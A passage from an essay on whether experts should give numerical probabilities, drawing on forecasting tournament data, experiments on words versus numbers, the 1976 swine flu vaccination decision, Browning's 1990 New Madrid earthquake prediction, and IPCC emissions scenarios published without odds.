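Experts still use words. Mandel and Irwin cite a count of United States National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words, and several studies in which people prefer words when they send a probability and numbers when they receive one. Habit and modesty explain some of this, but words also help people persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments, one in which people described the probabilities of abstract events to others online, and one in which academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government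 policymakers. The senders used language strategically to persuade. Someone who knows that a chance is 57%, and wants the audience to think it higher, would have to lie to say "66%" but can say "probable" without lying, and Bissell's "good chance" in 1961 had the same advantage.

### What a precise number adds and distorts

A reader can understand an expert's number and still gain nothing if the number was noise. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry any information, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters. They came from 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015 and covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the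 middle of the band that a vaguer expression would cover, and measured how much accuracy was lost.

Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will lose power by some date, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he does and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he doesn't.

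Now suppose the forecaster had written only "we assess that Assad will lose power", from which a reader can learn little more than that the chance is above one half. The middle of that band is 75%, so the forecast would score 0.0625 if Assad falls, which is better than the exact forecast, and 0.5625 if he stays, which is worse. If events like this happen 60% of the time, the exact forecasts average 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 over many cases. The vague ones average 0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.2625, which is about 9% worse.

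Rounding can help an overconfident forecaster. If a forecaster says 95% about events that happen only 80% of the time, rounding those forecasts to 75% improves the average score from 0.1825 to 0.1625. The tournament data could therefore have supported the sceptics' suspicion that any detail beyond a rough category is false precision.

Overall, the data contradicted them. The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on average when the researchers rounded the forecasts to each of three scales used in American intelligence.

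| Forecasters | Seven terms of Directive 203 | Low, moderate or high confidence | "We assess" or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The vaguest expressions lost a lot of information, especially from the best forecasters. But for everyone except the superforecasters, using the seven official terms reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Friedman and his co-authors emphasize that this loss was statistically significant, but few policymakers would notice it. The superforecasters' percentage losses also overstate the difference, because their error scores were so low to begin with that even a modest added error was a large percentage increase. The tournament therefore gives ordinary analysts a strong reason to choose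 from a defined list of terms, but only a weak reason to give an exact percentage instead.

The ability to make fine distinctions was fairly common. Forecasters with more education or better numeracy were hardly any better at it, once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy. Forecasters who had answered more questions, worked in groups or taken an hour of training were better. These findings give little support to an expert who declines to give a number on the grounds of being a "poet".

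We can draw only limited conclusions about AI from the tournament, because people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed and the organisers chose only questions that judges could settle. Friedman and colleagues say they can't speak to horizons of several years. The result shows that an expert who withholds a number may be withholding real information, at least when the expert is practised and the question is about next month or next season. We can't infer from this that the difference between 10% and 20% is informative when the question is whether AI will cause human extinction this century.

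Another gap in the tournament evidence is that the forecasters never answered in words. They all gave numbers, which the researchers blurred afterwards. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, compared numbers and words directly. They put 35 questions to 208 national security officials, mostly military officers, and to 1,561 people online. Thirty of the questions had factual answers, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five were forecasts. They randomly assigned people to answer either with percentages or with one of seven terms running from "remote" to "almost certain".

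People who used percentages had worse Brier scores than those who used words, by 14% among the officials and 11% online. Their estimates were more extreme. The officials' percentages were 26 points from 50% on average, against 19 points for those who used words. An analyst who feels fairly sure may start at 100% and come down to 95%, whereas one using words may settle on "very likely", which covers much lower probabilities. The gap in Brier scores depends partly on how the words are converted into numbers for scoring, and under two other conversions it shrank to 6 or 8% among the officials. It also came mostly from the worst assessors. In the better half of each sample, there was no significant difference between words and numbers.

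The two results are consistent if precision helps people who have practised forecasting. People in the tournament answered many questions, could revise their forecasts and, in some cases, had training, while the officials filled in a survey. In the argument about AI, this gives the replacement claim some support, because an unpractised outsider who gives a number will probably be too certain of it. But a scientist who knows a great deal about neural networks and has never had a forecast scored is also unpractised, and might be overconfident too. Some of this overconfidence may be easy to correct. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, worked with 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. But researchers can measure such an improvement only on questions whose answers they know.

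Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also tested how numerical odds affect the people who receive them. Opponents of numerical odds often warn that a figure will look more scientific than it is and make leaders too willing to act. The researchers gave officials and online respondents short invented scenarios, with the odds either all in words or all in percentages. In one, the Islamic State is holding three American aid workers. Analysts stress that their evidence is incomplete, but think it "likely" (65% in the numerical version) that the hostages are in a compound in the Syrian town of Manbij. If they are there, it is "very likely" (80%) that Special Forces can bring them out alive. Respondents rated their support for a raid, and for waiting for more information, on a seven-point scale.

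Numerical odds did not increase support for action in any group, despite the fear that they would make officials reckless. In a separate sample of 199 officials who saw only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 online respondents, numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points across three scenarios. In the main sample of 208 officials, the drop was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from one scenario.

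The caution may arise because numbers can be multiplied. Multiplying 65% by 80% gives 52%, so the raid has barely an even chance of rescuing anybody, while "likely" followed by "very likely" sounds much more promising. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open whether their respondents were thinking more carefully or just disliked basing a decision on figures. Caution can also be the wrong choice, since hostages can die while officials wait.

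This experiment comes closest to answering the last of the four questions, whether an expert figure would have prevented a bad decision. It offers modest support for the view that "three in ten" would have reduced enthusiasm for the Bay of Pigs. But the officials in the experiment had no plan of their own to defend, no exiles already in training and no advocate like Bissell in the room. Even without those pressures, seeing numerical odds shifted their responses by less than one point on a seven-point scale.

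### Whether audiences desert a cautious expert

The replacement claim also assumes that people who don't get a number from one adviser will turn to another who sounds surer. Radzevick and Moore tested part of this in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), a set of experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. Several advisers competed for customers in one experiment, while each adviser had a single customer in another. Advisers were overconfident in both, more so when they competed, and their overconfidence helped them sell.

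Van Zant (2021) notes that many researchers blame overconfident advice on the people who seek it, because they fail to hold overconfident advisers to account. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction, so people would find it hard to hold advisers to account for them even if they wanted to.

Gaertig and Simmons suspected that such findings failed to separate the adviser's manner from the content of the advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, most picked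 the one who included the uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was the word "probably", which people disliked when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident used it to qualify a forecast.

In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had participants choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value), though the difference was not always statistically significant.

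The two lines of research are compatible, because customers like an adviser who seems to know the subject, and giving a range or a percentage can be a competent way to express uncertainty. "Somewhere between 5 and 30%" sounds more considered than "I'm not sure", even if both speakers know equally little. Hinton's "wild guess" and Ibrahim's remark that anything beyond "not zero" would be guessing are closer to the answers that people rated lower. Experts who worry that giving a number will hurt their credibility may therefore hurt it more by declining to give one.

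Even so, none of these experiments tests the link on which the replacement claim depends. A test would need an expert who refuses to give a number and someone who plainly knows less but offers one. It would then measure whether people accept the substitute and act on it, and whether they choose worse than a group given the expert's own unreliable figure. In Gaertig and Simmons's studies, the advisers who were "not sure" still gave advice. In the climate experiments, readers could only guess what the experts meant and had no other source to consult.

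Experts also worry about how they will look afterwards, and the evidence on this is mixed. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, had people judge forecasters once the outcome was known. If a forecaster had called an event improbable and it then happened, using a number damaged credibility less than using a word. If the event did not happen, using a word was better for credibility. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. That may help explain why Kennedy took "fair chance" for an endorsement.

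The main study of whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments. When published figures came with numerical statements of uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, people became less confident in the figures but did not lose trust in their source, according to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*. An honest expert should want people to be less confident in an uncertain figure. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles argued that leaving out the uncertainty is also risky, because people who read very uncertain estimates as plain facts may end up feeling misled.

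The uncertainty in those experiments was about the kind of facts and statistics that make headlines, based on counts or measurements. Readers need much more patience with a range of 1 to 50% for the end of humanity, and they have no earlier figures from the same source to check it against.

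## Two public alarms: swine flu in 1976 and an earthquake prediction in 1990

Finding out whether a substitute number does harm outside a laboratory requires tracing it from the person who supplied it to the people who acted on it. Two American alarms are documented unusually well, which makes this possible. In 1976, government advisers kept their odds of an influenza pandemic to themselves while the president prepared to vaccinate the whole country. In 1990, a business consultant gave even odds of a major earthquake in the Mississippi valley.

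### The private odds of a swine flu pandemic

In January 1976 an unfamiliar influenza virus spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It killed one man and made about a dozen others ill, and blood tests suggested it had infected as many as 500. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. But investigators found no sign that the virus was spreading among people anywhere else.

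*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that a later health secretary commissioned, gives the fullest account of what officials did next. On 10 March, outside vaccine advisers to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) met to discuss the virus. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20%. Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent influenza specialist who attended, thought a pandemic very likely. The advisers did not argue about their odds and agreed only that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make a vaccine, and that officials should plan how to give it.

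The 2 to 20% range was for the chance that the virus would spread. A repeat of 1918 also required the virus to be exceptionally deadly, which few at the meeting expected. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some members may have had a similar range in mind for the chance of that severity. If so, the implied chance of another 1918 was between 0.04% (2% of 2%) and 4% (20% of 20%).

The experts told Neustadt and Fineberg their odds after the pandemic had failed to arrive, when a low figure looked wise. General Gray's "three in ten" for the Bay of Pigs has the same weakness. But some of the flu experts had also given numbers anonymously to academic researchers within weeks of the meeting, so they were evidently able to do it, though they resented having to.

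### From "strong possibility" to a million deaths

In a memorandum to his superiors, finished on 13 March, CDC director David Sencer wrote that there was "a strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza the following winter. Near the top, he noted that the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic and gave that pandemic's death toll. He never claimed that the new virus would be as deadly, but a reader could easily conclude that it would be.

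Two days later Sencer and James Dickson, a senior health official, took the matter to David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, who had previously run a university. Mathews asked what the probability was. Dickson answered "Unknown", and later recalled that he could see from Mathews's face that the decision was effectively made. Mathews later told Neustadt and Fineberg that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough for action.

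The same morning, Mathews wrote to the budget director that according to projections the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He seems to have doubled the toll of 1918 because the population had doubled. Most of the experts who had met five days earlier thought such a disaster improbable, but Mathews presented it as certain. Neustadt and Fineberg wonder whether he had failed to think it through or was trying to impress the budget director.

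*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, a later review of the decision, also reports that nobody at the experts' meeting equated the virus with 1918, and points to widespread speculation in the news media. But the CDC had itself mentioned 1918 at a press briefing in February, and Sencer mentioned it again in his memorandum.

Some later statements kept the experts' uncertainty. On 22 March, President Gerald Ford heard that a pandemic was "possible" and its probability "unknown". Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, refused to give a figure, except that he once offered "one to 99", which could mean a range of 1% to 99% or betting odds equivalent to 1%. Two days later Ford met a group of scientists and asked who was in favour of going ahead. They all raised their hands, though one of the experts later regretted not saying that vaccination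 should wait until the threat was clearly real. Ford then told the country that there was a "very real possibility" of an epidemic and that no one knew how serious it could be. His statement was much closer to the experts' view than Mathews's note had been, but he also asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every person in the country.

Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians were vaccinated, though nobody ever isolated the virus outside Fort Dix. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. Early monitoring suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death for every two million people vaccinated,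 which implies roughly 20 deaths.

Kilbourne's high estimate rested on weak reasoning, though one winter without a pandemic can't show that it was wrong. He believed that pandemics came every 11 years, a pattern he drew from 1946, 1957 and 1968. A longer historical review, which Neustadt and Fineberg cite, found irregular intervals averaging 12 to 24 years, depending on whether one counts doubtful cases. Those averages imply a chance of about 4 to 8% in any given year, before allowing for the outbreak at Fort Dix. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes a newspaper report that the world might be "due" for a pandemic, 37 years after the last.

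### Whether the odds would have changed the decision

Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that after a pandemic, no politician could tell voters that he had done nothing because the chance was "just two or five percent". Those figures are within the range the experts gave privately, so he was in effect saying that he would have acted on their numbers too. Others also had reasons to go ahead. One of Ford's advisers called Sencer's memorandum "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president turned it down. Cooper and several of the experts saw a chance to promote preventive medicine. Reuel Stallones, one of the CDC's advisers, reasoned that public health would suffer avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. He needed no probability to argue this, but he had to assume that vaccination itself does no harm.

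Knowing the experts' odds might even have strengthened the president's case for ordering a vaccine. The 1957 pandemic was not unusually virulent, yet it killed more than 60,000 Americans. A 2% chance of a repeat amounts to 1,200 expected deaths, and a 20% chance to 12,000. A vaccine would have prevented only some of them, but either figure is far above the 20 or so deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome.

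Injecting the vaccine was a separate decision from making it, though Sencer presented the two as one. Manufacturers had to start within weeks because they grew the vaccine in eggs, but the injections could wait. Russell Alexander, another of the CDC's advisers, wanted to stockpile the vaccine unless the virus reappeared. He asked what evidence should make the government stop preparing to immunize everyone and stockpile instead, and according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. The CDC's staff had a serious objection to waiting, because the vaccine took two weeks to protect people and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in that time.

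An explicit probability would have been most useful here, because people can revise it. As months passed without another outbreak, an estimate of 10% should have fallen, perhaps far enough to make waiting the better choice. An answer of "unknown" gave officials no estimate to lower. Neustadt and Fineberg write that as long as Cooper kept telling Ford that the probability was unknown, the president "was stuck".

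Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that "nothing beats an exercise in probability" for exposing assumptions. When two experts give different numbers, each has to explain why, and they start to examine each other's reasoning in detail. But Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that health officials would cooperate, since Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give numbers to Mathews and Ford. To get some of the benefit of a probability from experts who won't state one, Neustadt and Fineberg recommended Alexander's question, which asks what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be.

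The answer to the first three questions is yes. The experts had numbers and withheld them, and Mathews, who knew much less about influenza, spoke with certainty. The fourth is doubtful, because Ford's decision seems to have rested more on the odds being called "unknown" and on the show of hands than on Mathews's prediction of a million deaths, and some programme would almost certainly have gone ahead whatever the odds. A stronger argument that withholding the numbers did harm is that a falling estimate might have kept the vaccine in storage.

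### Even odds of an earthquake

New Madrid is a small town on the Mississippi in Missouri. Three earthquakes of about magnitude 8 struck the area in the winter of 1811–12. Iben Browning, who had a doctorate in zoology and advised businesses on the climate, believed that strong tidal forces from the Moon and Sun could set off another. He gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 within two days of 2–3 December 1990.

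The US Geological Survey's later account, *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), includes a statement from Memphis State University that put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the New Madrid area in any two days at about 1 in 60,000. Browning's figure was 30,000 times higher. This comparison is a little unfair to him, because his prediction covered smaller earthquakes and a window of about five days. Seismologists also gave about a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 15 to 30 years. If the risk is the same every day, that comes to between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 3,200 for any five days. Browning's figure was still at least 800 times as high as that.

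The tides did not justify such an increase. Careful studies had found no meaningful link between tides and earthquakes, and the tidal force due in December 1990 was less than 1% stronger than one in December 1982 that had triggered no significant earthquake.

Browning's reputation rested largely on a claim that he had predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. On a tape of the talk, he said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world at about that time. About 110 earthquakes of that size happen each year, or roughly one every three days. Still, when a Memphis newspaper reported his New Madrid prediction that November, it called him "a scientist who correctly predicted October's San Francisco earthquake", according to Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*. Giving the odds as "50-50" may also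 have helped him. In the experiments on advice, people did not mind a forecast with a numerical probability, and one day without an earthquake can't prove a 50% forecast wrong.

### Eleven months to an official rebuttal

Some seismologists objected early. Robert Herrmann of Saint Louis University, later one of the Geological Survey's co-authors, called the prediction "alarmist and irresponsible" in January 1990. In May a consortium of state emergency officials asked for a formal review from the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of scientists that advises the Geological Survey. The council declined because it considered the prediction scientifically insignificant. It had treated most of the 300 predictions it had received since 1977 the same way.

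In June, David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University, vouched for Browning's record in a memorandum that circulated widely. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* drew on it for a July article headlined "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and newspapers across the region repeated the story. Stewart's support allowed reporters to describe a dispute between scientists. Two newspapers revealed that he had promoted a psychic's earthquake prediction in the 1970s, but not until October. By then a magnitude 4.7 earthquake had added to the alarm, although the region had earthquakes like it every few years.

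The Geological Survey finally requested a full review on 20 September. A working group wrote it in less than two weeks, and the agencies released it on 18 October. The reviewers rejected Browning's method, his claimed successes and the prediction, but schools kept announcing closures. On 3 December closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri pupils out of school, and more than 30 broadcasting trucks were parked in New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people. No earthquake came, but Missouri homeowners had paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance, and state emergency agencies had spent $200,000 on their response.

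Some of this spending may have been worthwhile, since the region faced a considerable long-term risk. But the insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. Most of those applicants seem to have been responding to Browning's prediction rather than to the long-term risk.

### What an early figure could have done

The council put off giving a judgement, but other seismologists publicly rejected the prediction, and those at Memphis State gave a figure. Many scientists told journalists that nobody can predict earthquakes, but that a damaging one is always possible. Spence and colleagues think that people took the first half to mean that Browning couldn't be right and the second half to mean that he might be. "One in 60,000" would have been harder to misread. Even in the summary of the October review, the experts wrote only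 that an earthquake was no more or less likely on those dates than on any other two days, without saying how unlikely that was.

Browning supplied a number, and he knew less about earthquakes than the people who rejected it. But the press would have covered him even if the council had agreed to review his prediction, since the Memphis newspaper ran its story about six months before the council declined. An earthquake also makes a better story than no earthquake, and coverage stayed heavy after the official rebuttal.

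The delay still mattered because the July article depended on Stewart's support. If the council had agreed in May to a review that took less than two weeks, reporters could have had the result before Stewart wrote his memorandum. They would probably still have written about Browning, but would have found it harder to say that scientists took him seriously.

Memphis offers a rough comparison because Memphis State included a rebuttal of Browning with the earthquake safety leaflets it sent out, which other organisations did not do routinely. Spence and colleagues had the impression that this made people in the Memphis area calmer, but they admit that this is subjective, and one of them, Arch Johnston, ran the Memphis State earthquake centre. Memphis was still not very calm. Organisers cancelled or postponed concerts and plays, and the Peabody Hotel, usually full in the holiday season, was about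 15% full.

By late autumn, a better probability estimate could not have prevented much of the disruption. Many schools closed because they expected high absenteeism, which would have cut their state funding. Even officials who thought Browning was a crank had this reason to close. To keep those schools open, the experts would have had to persuade parents with their figure before the parents decided to keep their children at home.

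## Climate emissions scenarios published without probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose wording Budescu tested on readers, has official terms for expressing probability and has revised them several times. But it has almost never applied them to how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which is one of the two largest uncertainties about future warming. In 2000 the panel published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely.

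### The panel's likelihood scale

The IPCC reports to governments through three working groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote guidance to help the authors in all three express uncertainty in the same way. They defined five levels of confidence by probability, from "very low" for a claim with less than a 5% chance of being true to "very high" for one with more than a 95% chance. According to Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005), in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, the working groups took up the scheme unevenly, and the physical scientists used it more than others did. For the 2007 assessment each group could choose among several approaches. In 2010 the panel settled on common rules, and these are the main terms:

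| IPCC term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some of these bands overlap, unlike those in the American intelligence directive. An author can correctly describe an event with a 95% chance as either "likely" or "very likely".

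Confidence is now rated separately, and the ratings no longer correspond to probabilities. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the panel, explains that authors base the rating on how much evidence they have and how far experts agree. When other scientists proposed separating confidence from probability, Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai argued against it. If forecasters give a 99% chance of rain but say they have very low confidence in that figure, people will rightly ask how they can be so sure of something they barely understand. This objection is convincing for probabilities near 0 or 100% but weaker in the middle, where someone can sensibly give an unknown tennis player a 50% chance of winning. Kandlikar and colleagues also feared that authors would avoid awkward combinations of probability and confidence by leaving out whatever they understood least.

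### Forty scenarios, all "equally sound"

The panel's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* came out in 2000. A team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic used six computer models to turn assumptions about population, economic growth and technology into 40 emissions paths up to 2100. None of the paths included new policies to limit climate change, yet the world emits about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100 in the scenario called A2 and 5.2 billion in B1.

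The team wrote that there was "no single most likely, 'central,' or 'best-guess' scenario". When critics asked for odds, its organisers answered that the six scenarios they had highlighted were "equally sound". According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a later review for the US Climate Change Science Program, they denied that this meant equally likely but never explained what it did mean. The team left out probabilities partly because it had borrowed its method from planners at the oil company Shell, who start from stories about the future and usually avoid probabilities. The IPCC report also gives the more general reason that uncertainty from what analysts leave out through lack of knowledge is "in principle, non-quantifiable".

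Without probabilities for emissions, nobody can calculate the probability of a given amount of warming. Suppose there are only two emissions paths, and that the chance of more than 4°C of warming is 40% on the high one and 2% on the low one. If the two paths are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. If the high path has only a 10% chance, the overall chance falls to about 6%. Climate scientists could estimate the chance of such warming on each path, but the scenario team had declined to estimate how likely each path was. As a result, when the panel's 2001 assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, readers could not tell how likely 5.8°C was.

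### Other scientists supply the odds

Schneider, the co-author of the panel's guidance, had urged the scenario team to give odds, because users with less expertise would otherwise have to invent their own. He took the argument to *Nature* in May 2001, where he argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that combating global warming has to begin with assessing how likely it is. In July, John Reilly, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues warned in *Science* that if experts gave no judgement, the public would substitute its own.

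A substitute appeared in the same issue of *Science*, but it came from two climate scientists, Wigley and Raper. *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* covers 35 of the 40 scenarios, which they assumed were equally likely because the panel had given no odds. They also put probabilities on the climate's response. The most important part of that response is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel had long put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C without saying how likely the true value was to lie in that range, so Wigley and Raper assumed a 90% chance. They added distributions for the carbon cycle, the effect of airborne particles and the mixing of heat into the ocean.

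To combine these, they cut the distribution for climate sensitivity into 25 slices of equal probability and each of the other three into five. They ran a simple climate model once for every combination, for a total of 109,375 runs (35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5). In 90% of the runs, the world warmed by 1.7 to 4.9°C from 1990 to 2100, and the median was about 3.1°C. The chance of exceeding the panel's upper figure of 5.8°C came out at 0.6%, and of staying below 1.4°C at 1.7%.

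This was much more useful to a planner than a bare range. But if every scenario gets equal odds, the result depends on how many scenarios the modellers happened to write. If 10 of 35 scenarios have high emissions, the chance of high emissions is 29%. If a modelling group then adds ten more variants of the high-emissions scenarios, the chance rises to 44%, although nobody has learned anything about the future. Wigley and Raper wrote that the assumption needed further investigation. They also doubted the highest paths, because some imply so much ozone pollution that governments would probably act to protect health, which would also reduce the warming. They warned that the true range could be wider, since their model left out abrupt changes in the climate.

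Later researchers were often less careful. The American review found that many assumed the probabilities they needed, either by counting scenarios or by treating every value in the range as equally likely. Most analyses used only two or three of the 40 scenarios. Many scenario writers know this problem and prefer to publish an even number of scenarios, because when there are three, users tend to pick the middle one and treat it as a confident forecast.

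A scenario published without a probability can also reach people who know far less about it than its intended readers. In 2003 a consulting firm wrote a worst case for the Pentagon in which the North Atlantic's circulation largely shuts down and shortages cause 400 million people to migrate by 2020. The consultants admitted that it pushed the limits of plausibility, but did not say how unlikely it was. Their Pentagon clients understood what they had commissioned. When the scenario became public in 2004, the London *Observer* claimed to have obtained it secretly and used it to criticise the United States for staying out of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time. Other newspapers suggested that officials had suppressed it. *Global-Change Scenarios* treats the episode as a warning about extreme scenarios in a polarised debate. A stated probability might have helped, although the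 journalists seem to have been more interested in the supposed secrecy.

### The scenario authors' defence

Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature* with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. In the natural sciences, they reasoned, probabilities come from repeated observation, but the next century will happen only once. Emissions will depend on human choices, which are not random events. The choices also depend on one another. Low birth rates rarely go with high infant mortality, so an analyst can't assign a probability to each assumption separately and combine them as if they were independent. They concluded that putting probabilities on such a future would make experts appear to know more than they do.

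The first part of this defence assumes that probability must mean frequency. Someone who accepts subjective probability can have a degree of belief about human choices, as a juror does. Demographers and economists also routinely publish probabilistic projections of population and growth. The second part shows that the calculation is hard, because an analyst would have to estimate how likely low birth rates are given low infant mortality, and do the same for every other link.

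The fear that probabilities would hide ignorance is harder to answer. The usual reply is that an expert who knows little should give a wide distribution instead of none, but the American review, which mostly favours giving odds, concedes that such a distribution might be too wide to be useful. Wigley and Raper's range of "1.7 to 4.9°C" is also a fair example of what Grubler and Nakicenovic feared, since it looks like a measurement but rests partly on a count of scenarios. However, the scenario authors' refusal to give probabilities did not prevent the figure, because people who had not built the scenarios produced it instead.

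Other defenders of the decision pointed out that a forecast of emissions can change emissions. A government deciding whether to cut them can't sensibly begin by asking how likely cuts are. If analysts drop the high paths because they expect strict climate policy, and ministers then conclude from the remaining paths that strict policy is unnecessary, the analysts no longer have grounds for dropping the high paths. I think this is the best case for withholding odds from negotiators, but it applies less well to the scenarios of 2000. All 40 left out new climate policy, so the team could have given odds that assumed no such policy. The argument also doesn't apply to a city engineer, who has to cope with whatever the world emits.

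The American review concluded that the case for assigning probabilities is strongest when a scenario consists of one or two numbers and weakest when it is a detailed story. There is no exact boundary between a story about "high globalisation" and the next one, but it makes sense to ask how likely emissions in 2100 are to fall between 5.2 and 30 billion tonnes. The team's refusal to give probabilities was reasonable for the stories it began with, but most users ignored the stories and took the emissions figures.

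IPCC (2007) reported the dispute over assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios but did not settle it. It described Schneider's view that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision-makers will assign their own without the established techniques for controlling bias. It also described the opposing view that probabilities elicited from experts may misrepresent what they know.

### Choosing a policy without agreed odds

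Three years after his exchange with Schneider, Nakicenovic co-wrote a more constructive reply, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). It describes the normal procedure as "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on the odds and then analysts rank the policies. This works well for well-understood problems, but climate change involves deep uncertainty, which in the paper's definition can also include disagreement about models and values. Lempert and colleagues propose starting from the policies and asking under which futures each would fail. A robust policy does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of scenarios.

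For example, a town might have to replace its storm drains. The costs below are invented. They are in millions of pounds and include flood damage and the cost of enlarging the drains later, if needed.

| Drains | Cost if rainfall stays the same | Cost if it becomes much heavier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 10 | 110 |
| Expandable | 15 | 35 |
| Large | 30 | 30 |

In either future, the expandable drains cost only £5 million more than the cheapest option. They have the lowest expected cost if the chance of much heavier rain is between about 6% and 75%, so an expert who puts it at 20% and another who puts it at 60% can both recommend them.

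Lempert and colleagues do this by using computers to generate many scenarios and search for the ones in which a policy does badly. Their method brings in probabilities at the end, when analysts report how likely some bad future would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. In one of their examples, the choice of a near-term plan for cutting emissions depends on only two judgements, the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate.

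They also doubt that expert odds would constrain politicians, who tend to believe whichever odds best suit their values and priorities. This directly challenges Schneider and Reilly, because it suggests that the odds politicians use might be just as self-serving even if experts gave their own.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness of the method is that analysts still have to choose which models, policies and ranges to include. Leaving out a scenario as too far-fetched means judging its probability to be negligible. But if analysts include an absurd scenario, planners may spend money guarding against it. If heavier rain in the example had only a 1% chance, the small drains would be the best buy. Planners therefore need to know at least which scenarios are barely possible, and for more than a decade many users of the next generation of climate scenarios didn't know this.

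### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

After 2000 the panel left scenario writing to research groups, which produced a new set, the Representative Concentration Pathways, in the early 2010s. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the extra heating it assumes for 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It has coal use roughly quintupling by the end of the century. The groups did not give it a probability. Because it described a future without climate policy, many researchers used it as "business as usual". Most readers will take that phrase to mean what happens if nothing changes, which implies a high probability.

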